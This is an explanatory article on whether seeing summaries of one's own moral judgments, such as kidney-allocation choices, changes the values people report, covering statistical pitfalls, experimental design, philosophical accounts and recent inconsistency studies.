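# Does seeing a summary of one's own judgments change the values people report?

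## What is being asked and how it can be measured

After people answer a series of questions about particular cases, researchers can summarize the answers and show them the summary. It may be a score, a ranking of values, a pair of conflicting answers, a statistical model of their choices or a profile written by an AI. Researchers want to know whether people who see such a summary then report different values, how large the difference is, how long it lasts, and whether it corrects a mistake or comes from the feedback itself. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied versions of this question. It now matters to AI developers too, because they train models on human judgments and need to know what those judgments represent.

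For example, a person makes 20 choices, each between two patients who need a kidney when only one is available. One patient would gain more years of life from the transplant, and the other has a different claim, such as having young children or having waited longer. An experimenter tells the person that 12 of their 20 choices favoured life expectancy, and then asks what matters to them in deciding who should get a kidney.

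Each of the 20 choices is a judgment, an answer about a particular case. At the end, the person gives a reported value, which is a rating, ranking or statement of what matters to them and how much. The figure "12 of 20" is an individual summary because it comes from this person's own answers. If the experimenter had said instead that 70% of participants favoured life expectancy, that would have been a group summary, and the person would have learned nothing about their own choices. Research papers often use "preference" for both judgments and reported values, which can make it hard to tell whether people in a study chose differently or only described themselves differently.

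### From choices to weights

A count of 12 out of 20 is crude. It ignores how many years separated the two patients and everything else that differed between them. Researchers who want more usually turn to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. The model gives every option a positive score p, and the probability that option i wins against option j is

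P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) works through a small case in which a hundred people compare each pair among three patients. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. With the score of a fixed at 1.00, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, which predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. The match is not exact because two free scores have to account for three results. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

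That fit pools the answers of many people and so yields a group summary. To get individual ones, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, fitted a separate set of weights for each participant, one weight per patient feature:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Here A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on some feature, for instance decades of life gained, and β₁ is the weight the person appears to put on it. The fitting procedure starts from arbitrary weights, calculates the probability they give to each choice the person made, multiplies those probabilities together, and adjusts the weights to make the product as large as possible. With natural logarithms, a weight of 0.4 per decade means that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one with a decade more to gain gets the kidney about 60% of the time. The model assumes that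 the effects of the features add up and that nobody prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The weights only approximate the priorities of someone who follows a strict rule such as "children first, then years of life".

The weights fitted to people's choices can disagree with the values they report even before they see any feedback. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people who had finished five sessions of kidney choices to score how much each feature had influenced them. The participants with the steadiest answers relied on few features, yet they scored several others as influential. Noise can also produce such a gap, so it is not necessarily an error that feedback could fix. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares two ways of eliciting attitudes to risk, choosing between options and putting a value on them, and derives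 how much the results can differ when preferences are stable but answers are noisy. The gaps were largely consistent with stable preferences when only summary figures from each method were used, but largely inconsistent with them when richer data were used. Researchers therefore need to check whether noise could explain a mismatch between what people choose and what they say before treating it as evidence of confused values.

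### Why a before-and-after difference proves little

Suppose the person in the kidney example sees "12 of 20", then judges 20 new pairs and favours life expectancy in 10 of them. The share has fallen from 60% to 50%, and a natural interpretation is that the feedback made this person care less about life expectancy.

But people answer hard questions with some randomness, and 20 choices is a small sample. If each choice is an independent draw, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) for 12 out of 20 and √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) for 10 out of 20, both about 11 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 16 points, so a fall of 10 points is less than two-thirds of one standard error. Someone whose leaning stayed at 55% would show a drop at least this big nearly one time in three.

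Larger samples reduce this random error. With 100 people, the standard error of the average change is about 1.6 points. But averaging does not reduce errors that shift everyone's answers in the same direction, and there are several of these.

Regression to the mean is the best-known reason that people's scores can change when their views have not. Whenever two measurements do not correlate perfectly, people who score far from the average on one will on average score closer to it on the other. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) had the same people rate the same moral dilemmas a week apart and found a correlation of 0.66 between their ratings. If the spread of ratings is the same both times, people who start two points above the average will on average be only about 1.3 points above it a week later, even if nobody has changed their mind. An experimenter who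 gave feedback only to people with extreme scores would therefore see those scores move toward the average, and might well credit the feedback. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that regression to the mean is easily mistaken for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group.

A less obvious version of the same artefact cast doubt on about fifty years of experiments on choice. In the standard design, participants rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item tends to go up and the rejected one down, which psychologists took to mean that choosing changes what people like. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reviews a flaw in this inference that Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010. Ratings are noisy, so if someone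 gives two items the same rating and then picks A, they probably liked A more all along and rated it too low the first time. A's next rating would then tend to rise even if their liking had not changed. Chen and Risen checked this by having participants choose after both ratings, when the choice could not have influenced either. According to *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, the ratings spread apart by just as much.

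Feedback on values has the same problem. The count of 12 out of 20 and the person's first rating of life expectancy are two noisy measures of the same preference. If the count is higher than the rating would suggest, the rating was probably too low, and the next rating will on average move up towards it even if the experimenter never mentions the count. This shift looks the same as one caused by feedback. How much this matters depends on how informative the choices are. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a reply in which Sagarin and Skowronski showed that Chen and Risen's objection weakens as the choices become more random.

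Practice also changes people's answers. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the steadier participants based their choices on fewer features from one session to the next, although they saw no summary. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out what they think, and choice data alone cannot distinguish between the two.

Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the experimenter wants, which is called a demand effect. Someone who has just heard "12 of 20 favoured life expectancy" may take the next question as a test of consistency and answer to match, or may take the summary as a hint that they should have cared about something else. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong worried about demand effects even though they gave no feedback, and changed the characters' names between sessions so that fewer people would recognise the dilemmas.

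### The four groups an informative experiment needs

To account for these errors, researchers can randomly assign people to groups that share them and differ in one respect. In the kidney case, everyone would make the 20 choices and finish by rating how much life expectancy matters. Three of the groups would also give that rating once earlier.

| Group | What happens before the final rating |
|---|---|
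| True feedback | The experimenter shows participants their real count, such as "12 of 20" |
| False feedback | The experimenter shows a figure drawn by lot, such as "8 of 20" or "16 of 20", as if it were their own |
| Re-asking control | Participants see no feedback and simply answer again |
| No second look | Participants have given no earlier rating and see nothing |

Comparing true feedback with the re-asking control isolates the effect of seeing an accurate summary, because noise, regression and practice affect both groups alike. The experimenter should still compute the count for people in the control group, without showing it to them, to check whether their ratings drift towards it anyway. The difference between the re-asking control and the group with no second look measures the effect of answering the same question twice.

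If people given false feedback move towards the invented figure and the control group does not, then a number with no basis in their answers has changed what they report. The figure is drawn at random so that it carries no information about the person and regression to the mean cannot pull anyone towards it. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes research on choice that uses the same logic, in which Sharot and colleagues had participants make "blind" choices that felt like their own but were not. People may not believe such figures, but experiments on choice blindness have found that many fail to notice when an answer presented as theirs is not the one they gave. Chan and colleagues have also given invented assessments to people allocating kidneys.

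Comparing true with false feedback tests whether accuracy matters. If people move as readily towards a false 16 as towards a true 12, they are very unlikely to be recognising themselves in the number. The false figures should lie equally far above and below the true one, as 8 and 16 do around 12. Otherwise, the group given false feedback will have to change their answers more to match it.

This design controls for only some demand effects. Both feedback groups know that the experimenter has counted their answers, so that knowledge can't explain a difference between them. But a participant who wants to look consistent will follow a figure whether it is true or false. Asking again a week or two later, in a survey that doesn't mention the feedback, reduces this problem and also shows whether any change lasts. With 100 people in each group and 20 choices per person each time, the standard error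 of the difference between two groups' average change is about 2.2 points, so the study could detect a 10-point effect even though it would be too small to detect in any one person.

### How much answers move with no feedback

Several studies ask people the same questions again without showing them a summary, so they can serve as a control. Boerstler and colleagues gave online participants 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients switched from left to right and the features reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis of the larger of their two experiments covers 52 people who each gave at least 300 answers. These participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs meant to be easy, and 86 to 88% of the time on three hard pairs. In the smaller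 experiment, with 19 people, the figure for the harder pairs was between 90 and 95%.

This measure makes people look a little more consistent than they will in a before-and-after study, which compares just two answers. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time departs from it 14% of the time, but two of their answers picked at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In the opening example, if the person saw the same 20 pairs again instead of fresh ones and answered each with 86% reliability, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points. That is smaller than the 16 points for fresh pairs but still larger than the 10-point fall.

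Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause of the instability. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair). When asked to confirm each decision, they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. People wavered more when the two patients' scores, calculated with that person's own fitted weights, were closer together. This is a problem for feedback studies because close calls also reveal the most about where someone's preference switches from one patient to the other.

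The fitted weights also changed between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with about 73% for models of different people. When they simulated participants who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the models' predictions still matched for only 89% of pairs. So roughly half of the apparent drift in a person's decision rule comes from inferring the rule from 60 choices. Anyone who receives such a model as feedback is seeing an estimate with considerable error.

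The follow-up by Keswani and colleagues is much larger, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, more often when some features favored one option and some the other. Steadiness varied widely between people. A median split on each measure put 147 people in the steadier half for both their answers and their fitted models, and 153 in the less steady half for both.

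Like kidney choices, judgments about other moral dilemmas can change when people are asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone could cause one death to save several people, and had participants rate on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. When 288 people rated the dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, 49% of their ratings had changed, and those ratings moved by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases, the rating crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. These crossings ranged from 8% for a story about a surgeon who could kill one patient for organs to 20% for one about diverting poisonous gas.

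A third round, which 262 people completed, 241 of them attentively enough to count, suggests that most of these changes did not come from people thinking the dilemmas over and changing their minds. People who had shifted once were more likely to shift again, and those who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds accounted for only about 17% of the shifts in the first week. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same data, gives stronger evidence. Each point of movement in one interval went with about 0.39 points in the opposite direction in the other. Random variation around a fixed view would give about 0.5, because both intervals share the middle answer, and lasting changes would give a figure near zero.

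Rehren also looked at 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. After two and a half years, between 44 and 51% of the ratings had shifted, depending on the type of statement, and 13 to 20% had reversed. These rates are close to those for the dilemmas after one week, so most of what looks like change over years may already be present after a few days, though the comparison is rough because the rating scales differ.

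Some of this wavering may come from people who have no view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the old survey-research idea of "non-attitudes", answers that people give without holding an opinion, to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their outputs. They recommend repeating items across sessions to find such answers. But consistent answers don't show that a rater understood the question as the developer intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will agree with themselves on every repeat while answering a different question.

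## Three accounts of why reported values change

Suppose researchers run the four-group experiment on kidney choices and find that people who saw their real count changed their ratings more than people who simply answered again. They would know that the feedback had an effect, but not why. On the correction account, people noticed that their rating did not fit their own choices and fixed it. On the construction account, they had no settled rating and worked one out from the count. On the outside-influence account, a count of one's own answers should have very little effect, so the researchers should check whether the session also taught people something about transplants or about what others think.

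These ideas come from philosophy, psychology and political science respectively. Most of the people who developed them were not thinking about feedback on values, so applying their theories to it takes some interpretation.

### The correction account

People often hold moral views that conflict, and many want to resolve the conflict once they notice it. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a similar process of adjustment justifies the rules of logic. People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they cannot accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not amend. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) explain in *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman admitted that this was circular but considered the circle virtuous.

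John Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He called the end point reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's general principles agree with their judgments about cases because the person has adjusted each to fit the other. Either can be revised, and Rawls treated even the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust as a "provisional fixed point" that someone could in principle give up.

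Rawls admitted only considered judgments into this process, meaning those people make when they know the relevant facts, are calm enough to think and do not stand to gain from the answer. Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine Oona, who is trying to work out what makes a distribution of wealth just. She initially believes that the American economic system is unjust, but sets that belief aside because she may hold it only out of envy, or because she doesn't really understand how the system works.

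Rawls would also drop judgments that people make hesitantly, and some of his defenders disagree. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines someone who hesitantly favours one principle in nine cases out of ten and confidently favours its rival in the tenth. If only the confident judgment counts, the rival wins, which Knight finds bizarre. Feedback that counts all 20 kidney choices includes the close pairs that people waver over, many of which Rawls would drop.

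Philosophers also distinguish narrow from wide equilibrium. A person reaches a narrow equilibrium by finding principles that fit their existing judgments, adjusting the few that don't fit. To reach a wide one, they must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories about people and society, and they may overturn many of their original judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls and his follower Norman Daniels described the narrow version without endorsing it.

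Oona aims for a wide equilibrium. She compares a principle of maximising total well-being with one of fair access to social advantage, and finds that fair access fits more of her convictions. To bring her convictions into line with it, she gives up the idea that taxes should provide a good life for everyone and settles for education and healthcare. She also believes that nobody is truly responsible for their actions, which seems to rule out rewarding hard work. But she trusts her ethical convictions more than her metaphysics, so she keeps a modified form of the reward.

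A summary such as "12 of 20", or a set of fitted weights, is at most the start of a narrow equilibrium. It is a rough principle drawn from the person's own judgments. They can accept it and treat the choices that depart from it as mistakes, or they can decide they do not want the priorities it describes. But it includes no rival principle or argument, so Rawls would not have thought that someone who merely accepted it had finished reflecting. He once described the search for equilibrium as a kind of psychology that finds out which moral conceptions people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions. Researchers who show people their own answers, hoping to learn what they really value, have a similar aim.

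Many people change their minds about a case without thinking of a principle. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have a model of how this happens, which they call moral consistency reasoning. In the kidney example, someone might pass over a patient who drinks heavily, then a few pairs later favour a patient who smokes heavily. If they notice that they treated two similar cases differently, the mismatch bothers them. They can revise whichever answer they are less sure of, or look for a difference that would justify both. Perhaps the drinker had ignored a doctor's warning. They can test this by imagining that the smoker had ignored one too. If their answer about the smoker stays the same, the warning was not the reason, and they have to revise an answer or find another difference.

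The two original answers do not contradict each other logically, since they are about different patients. Campbell and Kumar call them practically inconsistent, because nobody could act on both if the two cases were the same case. They think people care about avoiding such inconsistency partly because they want to see themselves as having integrity, and partly because others will not trust someone whose moral reactions are unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents the model as an optimistic response to evidence that people's quick, emotional reactions often clash with their slower thinking, since consistency reasoning gives them a way to deal with the clash.

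Kumar and Campbell (2023), in *Precis of A Better Ape*, apply the idea to Britain's abolition of slavery in 1834, after about fifty years of public debate. Many white Britons already believed it would be wrong to treat white people as property. Once they came to see no relevant difference between white people and Africans, they had to extend that judgment to Africans. Eyewitness reports and the testimony of former slaves did much to change how they saw Africans, so they needed new information, and not only a look at their own opinions, to see the inconsistency.

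Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a prejudice can fit with a person's other beliefs and still be a prejudice. R. M. Hare argued that the forces people bring into balance may come from prejudice, and that no amount of reflection can make them a sound basis for morality. Peter Singer suspected that moral intuitions derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups to survive. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of someone who rates one job candidate above another because of a prejudice they don't know they have. The biased judgment may fit perfectly with everything else they believe.

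Knight replies that the charge underestimates how much a wide equilibrium demands. People must find out how others judge the same cases and try to explain the differences, seek out experiences that make up for the limits of their upbringing, and consider theories about where their views came from. Someone who learns that a belief merely reflects outdated ideas about religion or sex will probably drop it. Knight concedes that some prejudices would survive even this, but argues that no other method in ethics could remove them either. Kauppinen and Hirvelä add that critics must rely on their own moral judgments to decide which influences are irrelevant. They accept, though, that people unaware of a bias will keep trusting the judgments it produces.

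Knight's reply is a good defence of wide equilibrium, but it does not help much when people see only their own answers. For example, a summary might show someone that they always pass over patients from one ethnic group. This could shock them into changing if they had not noticed the pattern and believe that ethnicity should not matter. But if they believe that it should matter, the summary will match their principles and they will see nothing to fix. "Correction" here therefore means only that people remove what they themselves would call a mistake, which may bring them no closer to a defensible view.

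### The construction account

To correct a rating, a person needs something to check it against, and the psychologist Daryl Bem doubted that people always have it. According to his self-perception theory, developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, people learn about their own attitudes partly as an observer would, by looking at what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. In one of his examples, a man who wonders whether he likes brown bread concludes that he must, since he is always eating it.

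The theory applies only under two conditions. The first is that people's feelings give them little guidance. In a passage that Greenwald (1975) quotes, Bem and a co-author confine the inference to cases where "information from internal cues is weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". The second is that the behaviour looks freely chosen, because a man whose employer pays him to eat brown bread learns little about his tastes from eating it. Kidney choices meet the second condition, since nobody makes participants favour one patient. They may also meet the first, because few people have ever had to decide how many years of life should outweigh a long wait, and their feelings may not clearly favour any particular rating.

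Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reached a similar view from research on decisions. In *Knowing What You Want* (2011), they set out to challenge the assumption that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions bring these out without influencing them. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often form a preference while they are answering. He quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison with three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as they are, the second says he calls them as he sees them, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire best fits the research on preferences.

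His case rests on procedure invariance, the principle that two equivalent ways of asking about a preference should rank the options in the same order. One example of a violation involves two bets that he and Lichtenstein used. The safer bet offers an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offers a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Many people choose the safer bet but would demand a higher price to sell the long shot.

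If each price is the sum a person considers exactly as good as the bet, their answers imply:

price of safer bet = safer bet > long shot = price of long shot > price of safer bet

The chain ends with the sum it started from, so the person would have to prefer that sum to itself. Either their preferences are circular, or setting a price and making a choice do not reveal the same preference. Slovic argues that the second explanation covers most cases. When people set a price, they think in money and give more weight to the size of the prize. When they choose, they look for a reason they can defend, and a good chance of winning is an obvious one. The way the experimenter asks therefore affects the preference people report.

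Slovic applies this idea to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and does not claim that people invent all their tastes on the spot. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) describes people as building specific preferences from more basic values, because nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation. A person may care deeply about saving lives and about fairness without having a view on how many months of waiting five extra years of life are worth.

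On this account, a summary such as "12 of 20" can help someone answer a difficult question about themselves. It describes their behaviour, which Bem thought people use when their feelings are unclear. It is also a number, like the rating they are about to give, and by Slovic's reasoning about prices, a figure that converts so easily into a rating should carry extra weight. A person could turn 12 out of 20 into 60 out of 100 without considering whether a share of choices measures importance.

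The philosopher Douglas MacLean has pointed out a troubling consequence of this view for medicine. Doctors now usually explain the options and leave the main decision to the patient, out of respect for the patient's autonomy. But the doctor's explanation and questions may help create the preference that the doctor then appears to follow. If so, MacLean argues, the usual case for this arrangement fails. The same worry applies to a researcher who shows people a summary and then records their values.

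Slovic and his colleagues accept that questioners help to build preferences, and conclude that questioners should do so openly and well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic make this case in *Valuing Environmental Resources* about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect something like a wetland. They want survey designers to be architects who help build values rather than archaeologists who uncover them. Designers would help people break a hard question into parts and combine their answers by a clear method. Slovic adds that patients who reason in different ways can reach equally legitimate decisions, provided they have thought them through. This position is a reasonable answer to MacLean, but showing people a bare number followed by a rating scale does not meet its standard.

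*Rationalization is rational* (2022) offers a further defence, that reading reasons into one's own behaviour is a useful fiction. The reasons are fictional because instinct, habit or some other unreasoning process may have produced the behaviour. But such processes often contain good information, which people can use in later reasoning once they have put it into words. Someone who keeps favouring patients with young children may discover in this way that dependants matter to them. This defence works only if the behaviour was really theirs, because a person who finds reasons for an invented "16 of 20" learns nothing about how they choose.

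### The outside-influence account

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of non-attitudes, answers with no opinion behind them. In work published in 1964 and 1970, he examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. Many people changed sides, often without any trend in public opinion as a whole. Converse proposed that on some questions the public consists of people with firm opinions, who keep them, and people with none, who answer as if tossing a coin.

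This model makes an unusual prediction. If a share s of people have firm opinions on a yes-or-no question and the rest toss a fair coin each time, then the share who give the same answer twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

If 60% of people hold firm opinions, 80% of answers will match. The formula doesn't depend on time, so the figure is the same after two years as after four. If people were gradually changing their minds, matches would become rarer as more time passed between answers. Rehren's comparison of moral ratings over a week and over years roughly fits a constant rate. But a constant rate does not prove that people have no opinions, because random error around a settled view also produces one.

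If Converse's model is right, a summary would be close to useless for some people. Someone who decided all 20 kidney pairs by tossing a coin would have about a one in four chance of favouring life expectancy in 12 or more of them. A summary of "12 of 20" would then reflect chance rather than their values. Participants in the kidney studies chose much more consistently than a coin would, even on hard pairs, so the strict version of the model does not fit them, though some individuals may come closer to it. A person can also choose consistently between patients without having any opinion on how much life expectancy matters in general.

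James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, starts from Converse's problem and attributes people's lack of real opinions largely to incentives. One vote among millions almost never decides anything, so a busy person has little reason to study the issues. Economists call this rational ignorance. One person's voice matters much more in a small group that is discussing a question seriously, which gives participants a reason to think about it. They also read balanced material, question experts and listen to people who disagree with them. Fishkin expects their answers to change because they have learned facts and heard new arguments.

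On this account, a count of one's own answers should have little effect unless it leads people to look for information or talk to someone. Even when reported values change after a discussion, what people ultimately care about may stay the same. For example, someone who ultimately wants to save years of life may give more weight to waiting time after learning that years on dialysis shorten a patient's life, without changing that aim.

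It is hard to say whose values people report after a briefing. Most of the public never hears it, so few people actually hold the opinions it produces. Someone also has to decide which facts and arguments make a briefing balanced, and that decision always involves values. In the kidney case, a page on how patients come to need a transplant could make people think about personal responsibility, while a page on poverty and illness could lead them away from it. The answers might then roughly reflect what the organisers chose to include.

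Fishkin replies that the results show what the public would think under better conditions, rather than what it thinks now, and that this is a reason for others to take them seriously. Organisers ask people from opposing sides to check the briefing, and participants give their final answers in private without having to agree. He also argues that first answers are no purer than final ones, since they often reflect a headline or slogan that someone happened to hear. This argument is convincing when the first answer rests on ignorance of the facts, but less so when the person already knew the facts and weighed them differently from everyone else in the room.

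### Where the predictions differ

Each account could be true of different people, or of the same person on different questions. Someone may have firm views about children, vague ones about waiting time and none about whether past organ donors should have priority. The accounts are still worth testing against each other because they imply different predictions about whose reported values will change and when.

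If people correct mistakes, feedback should have the largest effect on those whose choices clash with their earlier rating, and almost none on those whose choices already fit it. If they construct values, it should have the largest effect on those with the weakest views. Another possible test is to remind people of their earlier rating just before the feedback. Greenwald discusses similar tests of Bem's self-perception theory against the older cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change an attitude to relieve the discomfort of acting against it. Under dissonance theory, a reminder should increase the discomfort and therefore the change. Under self-perception theory, it should reduce the change, because people have a clearer idea of their attitude and less need to infer it. Consistency reasoning also begins with a clash that people feel, so a reminder should strengthen correction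 too. Greenwald doubted that such tests could settle the dispute between the two theories.

False feedback does not separate the accounts cleanly. Someone who is falsely told that they favoured life expectancy 16 times out of 20, and believes it, has a reason to raise their rating, so raising it does not prove that they are confused. But if people can check a summary against values they already have, many should notice that a false one looks wrong, and on average they should change their ratings less in response to it than to a true one.

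The accounts are also less definite about how long a change should last. A preference formed for one decision can disappear afterward, but a person who remembers concluding "I care about life expectancy" may use that conclusion the next time. Corrections may not be permanent either. Rawls accepted that the same person could reach different equilibria depending on how their reflection went, so later reflection could produce a different result without either one being a mistake.

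The closest test of whether a change was a correction by people's own standards is to ask whether they endorse it once they know what caused it. The test is imperfect because their answer is itself a reported value, and people who have just explained a new rating may defend it to look consistent. It is most informative when the researcher reveals that a figure was false, since people then have an easy reason to abandon whatever they based on it.

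| | Correction account | Construction account | Outside-influence account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does true feedback change reported values more than re-asking? | Yes, mainly for people whose choices conflict with what they said | Yes, mainly for people with weak or unclear views | Hardly, unless it comes with new information or other people's views |
| Does false feedback move people as far as true feedback? | No, because many people will find that it does not fit them | Yes, as long as they believe the answers are theirs | Yes, but only because neither moves them much |
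| Does the change last? | Yes, and it carries over to new cases, unless further reflection overturns it | Often not, unless people remember the conclusion or act on it | Yes, for as long as people remember and accept what they learned |
| Do people endorse the change once they know how it arose? | Yes, because they see it as fixing their own mistake | Often not after false feedback; more often after true feedback and careful thought | Yes if they credit facts and arguments; no if they credit pressure or a one-sided briefing |

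## Showing people that their moral judgments conflict

On the correction account, people who notice they have judged two similar cases differently will want to resolve the discrepancy. Veronika Luptáková, Alex Voorhoeve and Matteo Galizzi tested this in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), presented at the 2026 annual conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP). After a pilot with 148 people and a first study with 451, they had 1,313 people judge five pairs of moral cases online and then judge them all again in the same short experiment.

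The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, but people often judge such cases differently because of the wording or which one they read first. In a pair about a kidney, for example, participants might judge in one case whether a doctor should give the only kidney to the younger of two patients, and in the other whether the doctor should refuse it to the older one.

Participants answered on a six-point scale. The researchers took the gap between the two answers in each pair, which could be from 0 to 5, and added up the five gaps. Someone who answered 2 and 5 on one pair and gave matching answers on the other four would score 3 out of a possible 25. The average score in the first round was about 5, and the two answers differed in 62% of the pairs.

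In the second round, a one-by-one group saw the cases on separate screens. A side-by-side group saw both cases of each pair on one screen, which psychologists call joint evaluation. A prompted group also saw the pairs together, but first looked at their own initial answers and said whether those answers were consistent.

| | One by one | Side by side | Side by side with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
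| Average inconsistency score, first round | 5.11 | 5.10 | 5.26 |
| Average inconsistency score, second round | 3.68 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Average of each person's percentage reduction | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent | 38% | 52% | 51% |

Simply asking again had a large effect. The average score in the one-by-one group fell by 1.43 points, about two-thirds of the 2.12-point fall in the side-by-side group. By the second round people had read all ten cases, so they may have remembered one half of a pair when they came to the other. Regression to the mean doesn't explain the fall well, because the score covers all pairs, and regression would make initially consistent pairs look less consistent as well as making inconsistent ones look more consistent.

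Putting the pairs on one screen added 15 percentage points to the average reduction. The difference is modest but very unlikely to be chance (p < .001). About 58% of the time, a random person from the side-by-side group would have reduced their inconsistency more than a random person from the one-by-one group.

The prompt may have added nothing. The average reduction was 48% in the prompted group and 38% in the side-by-side group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .069), and its size depends on how one averages. The researchers averaged each person's percentage reduction, so one person who goes from 1 to 2, a 100% increase, cancels out two people who go from 10 to 5. If the reductions are calculated from the group averages, they are 42% and 46%. The two groups also made almost the same share of their inconsistent pairs fully consistent.

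This is close to a direct test of whether seeing one's own judgments changes them. The prompted group saw an accurate record of their answers, and the one-by-one group controls for the effect of being asked again. But no group saw its own answers while judging the cases one at a time. Feedback might have had the largest effect there, because people who see two cases on one screen can already notice that their judgments conflict. The prompt made only a small difference, which could mean that seeing one's own answers has little effect, or that showing the cases in pairs had already produced most of the change. The prompted group also had to answer a question about consistency, so even a clear difference could have come from either the record or the question.

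The outcomes are also all judgments about cases, not general statements of what matters to people. Everything happened in one session, so nobody knows whether the participants would have given the same answers a week later.

Demand effects are a concern because two nearly identical cases on one screen may reveal what the researchers are looking for. Asking people whether their answers are consistent reveals it more clearly, yet the prompted group did not resolve more pairs than the side-by-side group. This is some evidence that people were not simply trying to please the researchers, but it is weak if most had already guessed the purpose from the display.

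Some participants may also have disagreed that the cases were equivalent. Luptáková faced a related problem in her doctoral thesis, *Inconsistency in moral judgements* (2025). In her study, 389 people from a representative British sample decided which of two groups of patients to treat. The usual principles for setting health priorities require favouring the more severely ill when the groups are the same size, but 44% of people did not always do so. She offers possible justifications for some of the ways people departed from those principles, so a departure is not necessarily an error. Similarly, someone who keeps two different answers to an "equivalent" pair may have found a difference that the researchers missed or thought irrelevant.

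### Noticing a conflict and resolving it

In *Fallible but improvable*, people who openly recognised an inconsistency in their answers were more likely to reduce it, as we would expect if people correct mistakes because they see them. But many recognised an inconsistency and left it in place, and others became more consistent without acknowledging that anything had been wrong. The paper concludes that open recognition is neither necessary nor sufficient for becoming more consistent.

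When people reduce an inconsistency without recognising it, the reason is hard to determine. They may have reconsidered each case carefully and reached the same answer both times, or they may have copied their answer from one case to the other because the two looked alike, which requires no view about either. People who recognise a conflict and keep it are hard to explain on a simple version of the correction account, but Campbell and Kumar's model of consistency reasoning allows for people who look for a relevant difference between the cases and believe they have found one.

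People are also less likely to recognise an inconsistency in their own moral judgments than in someone else's. Luptáková, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found this in two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people in Britain (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*). The same was true of judgments that had nothing to do with morality.

The researchers tested three explanations. The first was motivated reasoning, in which people avoid conclusions that make them look bad. Having to account for one's judgments to others is supposed to reduce it, but making participants accountable had no effect. The second was effort. People spent longer checking other people's answers than their own, but this accounted for only a fraction of the difference. The third was that people know too little about why others answered as they did to see how the answers might fit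 together. If so, they should have been less confident when assessing others, but the researchers found no support for this.

So the cause is still unclear, but the finding matters for anyone who designs feedback, because people left to find their own inconsistencies in a display will miss some that another person would catch. LSE's announcement, *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025), reports that the researchers see the finding as a reason to ask others to scrutinise our moral views. Doing so exposes us to other people's judgments, and therefore to the influences that the outside-influence account describes.

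### What people see when cases are side by side

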